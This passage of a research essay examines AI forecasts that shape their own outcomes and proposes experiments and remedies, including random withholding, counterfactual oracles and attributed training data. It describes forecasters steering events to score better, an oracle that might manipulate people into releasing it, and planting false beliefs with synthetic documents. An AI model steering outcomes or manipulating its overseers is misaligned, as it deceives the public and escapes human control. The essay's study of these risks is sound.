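If the influence strength λ is 0.3, the 30% forecast raises the chance of a run from 10% to 16%. With w = 0.6, the next model publishes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 16% = 24.4%, so the error falls to 14.4 points. Each generation multiplies the error by

w + (1 − w)λ

The table shows the error in percentage points when w is 0.6.

| Influence strength (λ) | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
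|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 20 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 14.4 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For values of w and λ between 0 and 1, the error persists in full only if w is 1, meaning the models ignore all fresh evidence, or λ is 1, meaning the forecasts completely determine the outcomes. Neither is likely for most AI forecasts, and Spiro found no clear influence even on human forecasters' opinions. But the error takes six generations to fall below one point when λ is 0, ten when it is 0.3 and 74 when it is 0.9.

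An error doesn't fade if every model repeats it. Suppose each model's estimate from the fresh evidence is 5 points too high, perhaps because they all learned the same bias from human writing. The error then settles at 5 / (1 − λ) points, which is 5 without influence (λ = 0) and about 7 when λ is 0.3. The weight w affects how long the error takes to settle but not its final size, so repeating old forecasts only delays the correction.

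The calculation leaves out the noise in real evidence. Even with 100 similar banks and a true chance of 16%, the share that suffered a run would typically differ from 16% by about 4 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out that many models publish different forecasts at once, and that the public's reaction may change from year to year.

The most important omission is a threshold in how people react. In the earlier example, a forecast above 50% raised the chance of a run from 10% to 80%. With w = 0.6, a first forecast of 40% leads to later forecasts of 28%, then 20.8%, and eventually 10%. A first forecast of 60% leads to 68%, then 72.8%, and eventually 80%. In the second case, new evidence makes the error worse because the forecasts keep causing the runs that seem to confirm them.

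### When old text stays in the training data

A successor that learns from many AI forecasts that came true might also rely more on such forecasts and less on fresh evidence. Hardt analyses a similar problem in which each language model learns from a mixture of fresh text and the previous model's text, and the models don't influence the fresh text. The error eventually disappears if the sum of the fresh shares over all generations grows without limit. If the fresh share starts at 40% and halves with each generation, the sum never exceeds 80%, and an initial error of 20 points never falls below about 7.8 points.

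Developers also tend to keep old text when they add new text. Suppose the first model learns from a collection that reflects the 20-point error. Each generation then adds as much text as the original collection contained, 40% of it fresh and 60% written by the latest model. By Hardt's formula, the error falls to 16, 13.9 and 12.5 points over the next three generations. After ten generations it is still 8.5 points, compared with 0.1 if each model had learned only from the newest text.

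These results assume that every model matches its training text exactly and treats old and new text alike. A later model that used dates to give less weight to old forecasts could correct the error faster.

Hardt also shows how to estimate where such a sequence is heading from three consecutive models. In the bank example with λ = 0.3, the forecasts are 30%, 24.4% and about 20.4%. The second drop is 0.72 times the first, and if that ratio continues, the forecasts will approach

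(24.4 − 0.72 × 30) / (1 − 0.72) = 10%

This recovers the right answer without anyone knowing w or λ. But it wouldn't remove a bias that all the models share, and it fails if the bank's condition or the public's reaction changes between generations.

### A forecaster that looks best on its own data

Developers of ordinary prediction systems, such as credit-risk models, often retrain them on the latest outcomes when the data change. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this retraining converges even though each new version of the model changes the data. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, it converges if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how steeply the loss rises as the model's settings move away from the best ones. In the linear bank example, retraining on outcomes alone (w = 0) multiplies the error by λ each time.

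The process ends at a performatively stable forecaster, one that no other forecaster outperforms on the outcomes its own forecasts produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a forecaster to an echo chamber, because the data it learns from never give a reason to change it. They add that stability is easy to check from those data, but finding the best forecaster requires knowing what would have happened after other forecasts.

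In the example of the bank with a threshold, if a model publishes 80%, runs happen 80% of the time and its expected Brier score is 0.16. On those outcomes, a forecast of 10% would have scored a worse 0.65, so retraining on them doesn't favor a switch to 10%. But if the model had published 10%, runs would have happened only 10% of the time and it would have scored a better 0.09.

A forecast that misstates the risk can still score better than a correct one, though. Suppose a run has a 30% chance without a forecast and λ is 0.3. Retraining settles on 30%, which is correct and scores 0.21. A forecast of 15% would lower the chance of a run to 25.5%, still well above the published number, but it would get a better score of 0.201 because a rarer event is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, to distinguish it from learning. Retraining avoids steering here because each new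 version treats the latest outcomes as fixed.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also use outcomes to grade a language model directly, through reinforcement learning. The model answers the same resolved question several times without seeing the outcome. Each answer receives a reward based on what happened, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. This gives the model a much clearer signal than web pages that may not mention the result.

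Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used AI to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 5,120 yes-or-no questions, also generated from news. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions.

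| Work | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Correctness plus a version of the Brier score | Better probability scores than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 later questions |
| Turtel and colleagues | Logarithm of the probability given to the right answer | Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | Brier score | Metaculus baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 |

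The baseline score is 0 for a forecaster who always answers 50% and 100 for one who is always certain and right. Mantic's gain is roughly equal to raising the typical probability on the right answer from 65% to 69%. The gain put the model slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. When Mantic trained the model without background research and special forecasting tools, the gain was about 3 points instead of 7.

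Turtel and colleagues also roughly halved their model's average calibration error on the Metaculus questions, from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model hardly helped, which suggests the improvement came from learning how far to trust evidence, not just from smoothing out random variation.

How well a model learns from outcomes depends on the reward used in training. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their model became so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero. When they used only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Combining the two rewards cut this to about 4%. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same questions to compare five rewards that all favour honest probabilities in theory. Most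 of the resulting models beat the untrained one. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, but training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration.

Even a reward that favours honesty can produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. One common method compares each answer's score with the average for its group, then divides by how much the group's scores vary. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers lie close to 80%. Their Brier scores vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the variation removes this difference and gives the more likely outcome too much weight, so training pushes the answers towards about 94% instead of 80%, and this target rises further as the answers rise.

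Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *AlphaBet* by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. The model's first choice was about equally accurate either way, but the division made its probabilities too extreme. Training without the division on 1,028 Polymarket events, with each event used at several dates, improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score covers several possible answers and can be as high as 2.) The three projects in the table also leave out the division.

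### Whether this punishes misplaced trust

During this kind of training, the model normally forecasts events that have already happened, so it can't earn a reward by influencing them. If it relies too much on an AI forecast it remembers, its score should fall.

The penalty for trusting silent forecasts too much can be small. In the earlier example with λ = 0.3, it added only about 0.003 to the successor's average Brier score. At that size, it would take roughly 1,300 outcomes for the right level of trust to score better by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. These training sets contain enough outcomes in principle, but the model must also be able to recall an AI forecast for enough of the questions.

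Even if the successor's own forecasts were kept private, training could also reward the mistake if other published forecasts, such as its predecessor's, had moved the outcomes. In the same example, the right slope for silent forecasts was 0.4, but the slope learned from the public record was 0.58. If published AI forecasts had influenced 10% of the training questions in this way, and the forecasts varied as much on those questions as on the rest, the successor would learn a slope of about 0.42. If they had influenced every question, it would learn 0.58.

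A model may also have seen resolved questions in its pretraining data, as Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Chandak and colleagues used questions that resolved from January 2024 onwards, but Qwen3 has no official cutoff and sometimes gives June 2024 when asked. If it had already seen any of the early questions, training would reward memory rather than judgment on those questions. Before editing, more than 40% of their selected questions also contained the answer, and training on the unedited questions made the model worse at forecasting. Xu et al. add that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise that outcome.

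Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a version of Qwen3.5 on 2,113 Polymarket questions. They hid the market price because models that saw it moved their forecasts towards it without reliably beating it. The trained model searched for its own evidence, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions, which excluded any with market prices near 0% or 100%, it scored 0.254 (lower is better), slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. Training improved the model's calibration but did not make it a good independent forecaster on these questions.

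Hiding other forecasts also gives a model little practice in judging them. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, but a news story quoting an AI forecast could still have passed their filters. None of these projects tested whether training changed how much a model trusts an earlier AI's forecasts. The best indirect evidence comes from Mantic, whose trained model made forecasts less like those of most leading models. The best mixture of five forecasts used two from this model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Training on outcomes may therefore reduce some errors that models share, but the difference could also come from Mantic's forecasting tools.

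Training on live questions could again let forecasts influence the outcomes they are scored on. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model forecasts events that haven't happened yet and receives its reward once the outcomes are known. If developers keep those forecasts private, they can't influence the outcomes any more than forecasts about the past can. If developers publish them, a forecast that causes its own success earns the same reward as one that shows foresight. Turtel and colleagues trained only on past events and say they did not evaluate such feedback.

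### Grading forecasts with later forecasts

Outcomes can't correct a long-range forecast until they happen. For example, ForecastBench's questions about 2034 won't help train a model in 2027. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests using a model's own later forecasts to grade its earlier ones in the meantime. The proposal is for models that pursue only near-term rewards, and so may give impressive answers instead of accurate ones when the outcome is far away.

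In Arun's example, a presidential election takes place on November 7. The model forecasts the result in October. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in August it predicts its September answer. Training rewards the August and September answers for matching the next month's answer, and the October forecast for matching the result. This is the reverse of a forecast echo, because training fits the earlier forecast to the later one.

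A bias that affects every step can build up. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning and an optimistic bias always adds 5 points to the model's forecast. Its October forecast is 55%. In September it correctly predicts that October forecast but adds another 5 points, giving 60%, and in August the same process gives 65%. A direct forecast in August would include the bias only once. Arun notes that the bias grows by a fixed amount per step, as in this example, if the model expects a Brier-score reward, but can grow exponentially if it expects a logarithmic one. An error that comes only from too little knowledge of elections needn't build up, because it enters once, in the final forecast.

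Arun expects training to remove the bias quickly. Each of the three forecasts is 5 points higher than it should be given the next step, so training can penalise all three. Once the model stops adding points in October, there are no inflated answers for its September forecast to predict. This depends on including the final outcome. Otherwise the model could give any number without penalty, as long as it gave the same one each time, just as successors with w = 1 would repeat their predecessor's error forever. The argument is plausible, but Arun reports no experiments.

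A real outcome still can't correct a forecast that caused it. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new models. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company sees the forecast and speeds up to avoid falling behind. The forecast comes true, so training rewards it.

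## Ways to test for the effect and to prevent it

No known experiment has trained a model on AI forecasts and their outcomes and then measured how much it relies on new AI forecasts. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply with methods they already use, and the results would help them choose between the possible remedies, some of which are costly.

### The missing experiment

The experiment needs an invented AI forecaster, Meridian, and 1,000 invented events such as bank runs. Meridian gives 500 of the events an 80% chance, and 400 of them happen. It gives the other 500 a 20% chance, and 100 of them happen.

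Researchers would write three sets of documents with these forecasts and outcomes. In the foresight set, Meridian finds problems in the banks' accounts, and depositors leave because of those problems without having heard of the forecast. In the influence set, Meridian picks its numbers at random, and depositors stay or leave because of what it published. The unexplained set gives only the forecasts and outcomes, as most web pages would. The researchers would then train three copies of one open model, each on a different set.

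Slocum and colleagues have shown how to do this cheaply. For each false claim, they used a small Claude model to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80, excluding training. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 for each fact. A pattern spread over 1,000 events is probably harder to learn than one repeated claim, so 40 documents per event, or 40,000 per set, would be a sensible start.

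The documents should also take many forms. When Slocum and colleagues varied the writing instructions more, their models did no better on direct questions about a claim but were much more likely to apply it to indirectly related problems. Applying Meridian's record to new questions is a problem of this kind.

Researchers could put the record of forecasts and outcomes in a prompt instead of training a model on it, but that would not show what a model learns from training. The difference can be large. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, even models trained to accept facts from their prompts gave up those facts more easily when repeatedly challenged than models trained on documents about them.

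Pretraining new models would be more realistic than fine-tuning existing ones, but it would take much more computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Fine-tuning takes little enough computing that researchers could repeat the test with new names and events, which would show how much the results vary by chance.

### What to measure

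The main measurement is the weight that each copy gives to a silent forecast. The model first estimates the chance of a new event by itself, and then learns that Meridian gave 80% in a sealed file that nobody opened. If the model moves from 50% to 65%, the weight is

(65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5

Researchers who study how people take advice call this the weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the final answer alone doesn't show how much the advice influenced someone, because a person whose answer is close to the advice may have started there.

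The test should also include forecasts that Meridian published. If nothing else is known about the new events, these are the right answers after an 80% forecast:

| Training documents | Silent forecast | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 80% | 80% |
| Influence | 50% | 80% |
| Unexplained | 65%, if foresight and influence seem equally likely | 80% |

The published forecasts help distinguish understanding from general distrust. A copy that had learned from the influence set only that Meridian was a fraud would give low answers in both columns.

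To measure each copy's confidence in itself, researchers could tell it that it is an AI forecaster and ask it about real events after its training cutoff. They would check how extreme and how well calibrated its answers are, then show it a market price that disagrees and measure how far it changes its forecast. Because all three sets contain the same numbers, a copy that only imitated Meridian's 80% and 20% would do so whichever set it had learned from. A consistent difference between the copies would have to come from the documents' claims about causes.

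In the last test, researchers would describe an unnamed forecaster as an AI in half of the questions and as a human in the other half. If training made the model give more weight to the forecaster only when it was described as an AI, the model has learned something about AI forecasters. An equal increase for both would mean that it has learned to trust forecasts in general. The two descriptions must otherwise use the same wording, because Bo and colleagues found that models rated an "expert algorithm" as more trustworthy than a plain "algorithm".

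Researchers should also run this test on the untrained model, since it may already treat the labels differently. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to an AI instead of giving no source lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral and raised it by 0.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini. These effects are small, but the study measured agreement with written statements, and labels may matter more for forecasts.

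### Results for and against the worry

The worry would gain support if the unexplained copy answered close to 80% for silent forecasts, much like the foresight copy. If the influence copy did so too, even text that explained the cause of each outcome would not protect a successor. If the foresight or unexplained copy held on to its own estimates more firmly than the influence copy did, that would be evidence that this trust extends to the model itself.

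The worry would lose support if the influence copy answered about 50% for silent forecasts and 80% for published ones, while the unexplained copy stayed at or below 65%. It would also lose support if Meridian's forecasts didn't affect the copies' answers, provided the copies could recall roughly how many of its 80% forecasts had come true. If they couldn't, the training may have failed.

An effect found in this experiment might be too weak to matter in practice, because Meridian's influence is complete and real influence is probably much weaker. In the earlier example with λ = 0.3, mistaking influence for foresight raised the answer for a silent 80% forecast only from 62% to 67%. Detecting a 5-point difference would take many more test questions than detecting a 30-point one. Real web text also contains far fewer pages about any one forecaster, so researchers should repeat the training with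 smaller sets of documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with as few as 500.

### Recording who saw a forecast

The easiest remedy is to publish more information with each forecast, such as when and where it became public and whether the people who could affect the outcome received it. Readers could then identify forecasts that can't have caused the outcome, such as those that stayed private until after the event.

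It is harder to record who saw a forecast than when it was issued. Newspapers and social media repeat forecasts, and chatbots give many of them in private conversations that companies have good reason not to publish. Audience size is also a poor measure of influence, since one central banker who reads a forecast about Harbour Bank could affect the outcome more than thousands of other readers.

A successor might also fail to use the information. Slocum and colleagues began each training document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the warning. Yet training on the documents implanted plausible false claims about as well as it did without the warning, which clearly helped only with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A note that "12,000 depositors saw this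 forecast" could have just as little effect. Small models learned to use statements about provenance after special training, but those statements were in their prompts.

### Withholding forecasts at random

Medical researchers have developed a more reliable method for a similar problem. Doctors use a score called ASPRE to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. They give aspirin to women at high risk, which prevents some cases. If researchers later update the score using these women's outcomes, the updated score will underestimate the risk for similar women who don't get aspirin.

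Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose not calculating a score for a randomly chosen group of women. Doctors would treat these women as they did before the score existed, and researchers would use the women's outcomes to update the score. Studying women who received a score but no aspirin isn't enough, because the score affected who went untreated.

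The women without a score are at a disadvantage, since doctors may miss some who need aspirin. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives are often worse, because an inaccurate score harms everyone who relies on it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best number to leave without a score is about 10,300, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300. They did not have the original patient data, so they used artificial data designed to resemble it. Under their assumptions about how fast a score improves with more data, the best number grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large would need about twice as many.

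AI developers could do the same with forecasts. Their system would forecast every question, but they would keep a random share of the forecasts private until the outcomes were known. The private forecasts reveal the slope for silent forecasts, ρ, while the public ones have the slope λ + (1 − λ)ρ. If the two slopes were 0.4 and 0.58, then

λ = (0.58 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.3

This would need a fairly large record. If all the forecasts are 80% or 20%, it takes about 320 private forecasts for the gap between 0.4 and 0.58 to equal two standard errors, even when the public slope is known exactly. A developer who withheld 5% of its forecasts would need about 6,500 questions in total, more than Metaculus's three annual tournaments provide in four years. Withholding 20% would cut this to about 1,600 questions, or roughly a year's worth.

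The choice has to be random here too. Forecasts that nobody happened to read are also silent, but they tend to be about obscure subjects, which an AI may be better or worse at predicting than bank runs. An average over all questions could also hide the cases that matter most. If 99% of an AI's forecasts have no readers and 1% start bank runs, the average influence will look close to zero. Developers would therefore have to withhold some forecasts that the public would otherwise notice. Withholding the false alarm about Harbour Bank would have saved the bank, but withholding a correct warning could cost depositors their savings.

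Withholding one developer's forecast on a question also isn't enough if others publish similar ones. On ForecastBench, the organisers would have to withhold every entry's forecast on that question, and people could still ask a chatbot for one.

### Forecasts that assume nobody is listening

A developer could also ask for a forecast of how likely an event is if nobody sees or acts on the answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a system with an incentive to answer this question honestly. They use "oracle" to mean an AI that can only answer questions, and they worried that a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it.

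A counterfactual oracle answers every question, but with some small probability a computer hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy, using a rule such as the Brier score. If people see the answer, the oracle's reward is zero, regardless of what it said or what happens next.

The oracle can't predict which answers the computer will hide, and only hidden answers affect its reward. Its best policy is therefore to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer. A self-fulfilling forecast would not increase its reward, so it would forecast 10% for Harbour Bank.

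Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones stayed high. If a company would have earned 6 without a prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true after publication, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

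An investor who wants to know what the company will earn would prefer 10.5. The counterfactual oracle gives up some accuracy in its public forecasts so that it has no incentive to steer events. A successor that read only those forecasts and their outcomes would underestimate how well the oracle can forecast, since every profitable company earned more than it predicted. The hidden forecasts would show its accuracy fairly, so developers should publish them with their outcomes afterwards.

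After an oracle's answer is erased, nobody should ask another oracle the same question and read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle might expect this, and would then predict what happens when people read the other oracle's forecast. Random withholding faces the same difficulty when many AI forecasters are in use.

Later work describes the design with causal diagrams. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer, and bases the reward only on the unread answer. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers are hidden only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. Nobody then has to hide real answers, but unless some are hidden, no outcomes can show whether the AI correctly models a world in which nobody reads the answer.

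The simplest version of the idea, telling an ordinary model to assume that nobody will act on its forecast, has the same problem. It takes almost no effort, but if the developer then publishes the forecast, people will have seen it before the outcome occurs, so the developer can fairly score only the forecasts it withholds.

A model could also misread the instruction. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. Even a good conditional forecast might estimate the wrong probability. Banks whose depositors ignore a warning are probably sounder than average, so the chance of a run on a bank "if nobody acts on the forecast" could be lower than the chance of a run on the same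 bank if the forecast were hidden.

Researchers can use games to check such answers. According to Alexander, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They could replay the same position many times, showing players a forecast of war in some games and hiding it in others. This would measure the forecast's influence directly and give a correct answer for what happens when the forecast is hidden. The results would not show how depositors react to a forecast about their bank.

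### Removing forecasts from the training text

Developers could delete AI forecast records before training, so that a successor can't repeat old numbers or learn from misleading successes. Tice and colleagues showed that filtering on this scale is possible when they removed most discussion of AI from their pretraining data, using a list of blocked terms that matched 9.3% of it. A filter for forecasts could be much narrower, though it would still miss many news stories about forecasts.

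Deletion also removes real evidence. A successor trained on no text about ForecastBench or the Metaculus tournaments would lack the evidence that the best AI forecasters had matched professionals by 2026. It might rely instead on older opinions about computers, or on its general view of experts, and give good AI forecasts too little weight.

More seriously, the filter would remove the forecasts but leave the outcomes in the training data. If the successor reads about the run on Harbour Bank but not about the forecast, it may conclude that sound banks are fragile. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the errors of a model trained without the old forecasts grow with the forecasts' influence and with the difference between new and old forecasts. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the old AI gave certain banks an 80% chance of a run. If a new AI publishes 60% for similar banks, a successor that learned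 only from the banks' condition and their outcomes will overestimate the chance of a run by 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points.

Removing only forecasts that are still open, such as ForecastBench's forecast for 2034, would lose less useful information, because they don't yet provide evidence about skill. Developers can also discourage a model from echoing a forecast in its prompt by scoring it on what it adds to that forecast. This doesn't work for a forecast the model remembers from training, because nobody knows which number to compare its answer with.

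Adding text may work better than removing it. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's choices more than filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Developers could add accurate accounts of forecasts that caused their own success. An easy way to test this would be to train a copy on both the unexplained set and the influence set about Meridian.

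### Training on who said what

A more ambitious proposal would change how training data represent claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. In its training data, only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would count as facts. Almost every other claim would appear as a record that a source had made it, with the source's name, the place of publication and the time.

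A web page that claims X would therefore be recorded as "source S asserted X". In one of the paper's examples, the data correctly record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though that claim is false.

Whether X is true becomes a latent variable, something the data don't contain directly and the system has to infer. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the assertion. One component, the Explainer, suggests such explanations, and another, the Predictor, estimates their probability. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to explain the data better than a separate story for each assertion, because one fact can account for what many sources say. They present this as an assumption that still needs testing.

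This would prevent some of the errors in learning from forecasts. If an AI gave an event in 2028 a 90% chance, the system would not treat the event as having happened. If an AI resolved a question incorrectly, the data would record the outcome only as that AI's assertion. If forty news stories reported one forecast, the system could trace all forty assertions to a single source, although it would still have to work out who had copied whom.

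However, the change of format does not show whether an AI foresaw an outcome or helped cause it. For Harbour Bank, the data would contain the AI's assertion and the measured fall in deposits. Both records would be accurate, but they would fit either a weak bank or a public frightened by the assertion.

Bengio and colleagues also require the system to model causes. It must distinguish between learning that a forecast was published and considering what would happen if someone set the published number. If a well-informed AI publishes an 80% chance of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank was already weak. If someone instead sets the number to 80% by hand, it is not evidence about the bank's past, and any effect it has on what happens next is the forecast's influence. To teach the system this difference, they suggest adding results from small artificial situations in which predictions affect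 outcomes to the training data. It is unknown whether a model could apply those lessons to bank runs.

The causal model would also help the system avoid publishing harmful forecasts of its own. A published number should still match the Predictor's estimate after the Predictor allows for the effect of publishing it. In the Harbour Bank example with a threshold, both 10% and 80% meet this condition. Ordinary software around the Predictor would then choose one of them, or publish nothing, using explicit rules that people can inspect.

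A later version of the system could still inherit a misleading record. The training process never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its own published predictions, but Bengio and colleagues allow those effects to enter the next version's data as ordinary observations. The next version can treat the old predictions as possible causes, but to estimate their influence it needs data such as forecasts that someone varied or withheld at random. Without such data, a system that initially considered foresight and influence equally likely would give 65% after a silent 80% forecast from Meridian, however many outcomes it had seen. That is more cautious than fully trusting the record, but the right answer for Meridian is either 80% or 50%.

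The full proposal would be expensive to try. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting text into attributed claims but have no finished method, and they don't intend to build the system from an existing language model. They do suggest fine-tuning an existing model on such data as an early test. The Meridian experiment could include a simple version of this test. Researchers would rewrite every claim in the unexplained documents as an assertion by a named source, then train a fourth copy of the model on the rewritten documents. If attribution alone helps, this copy should give silent forecasts less weight than the copy trained on the original documents.
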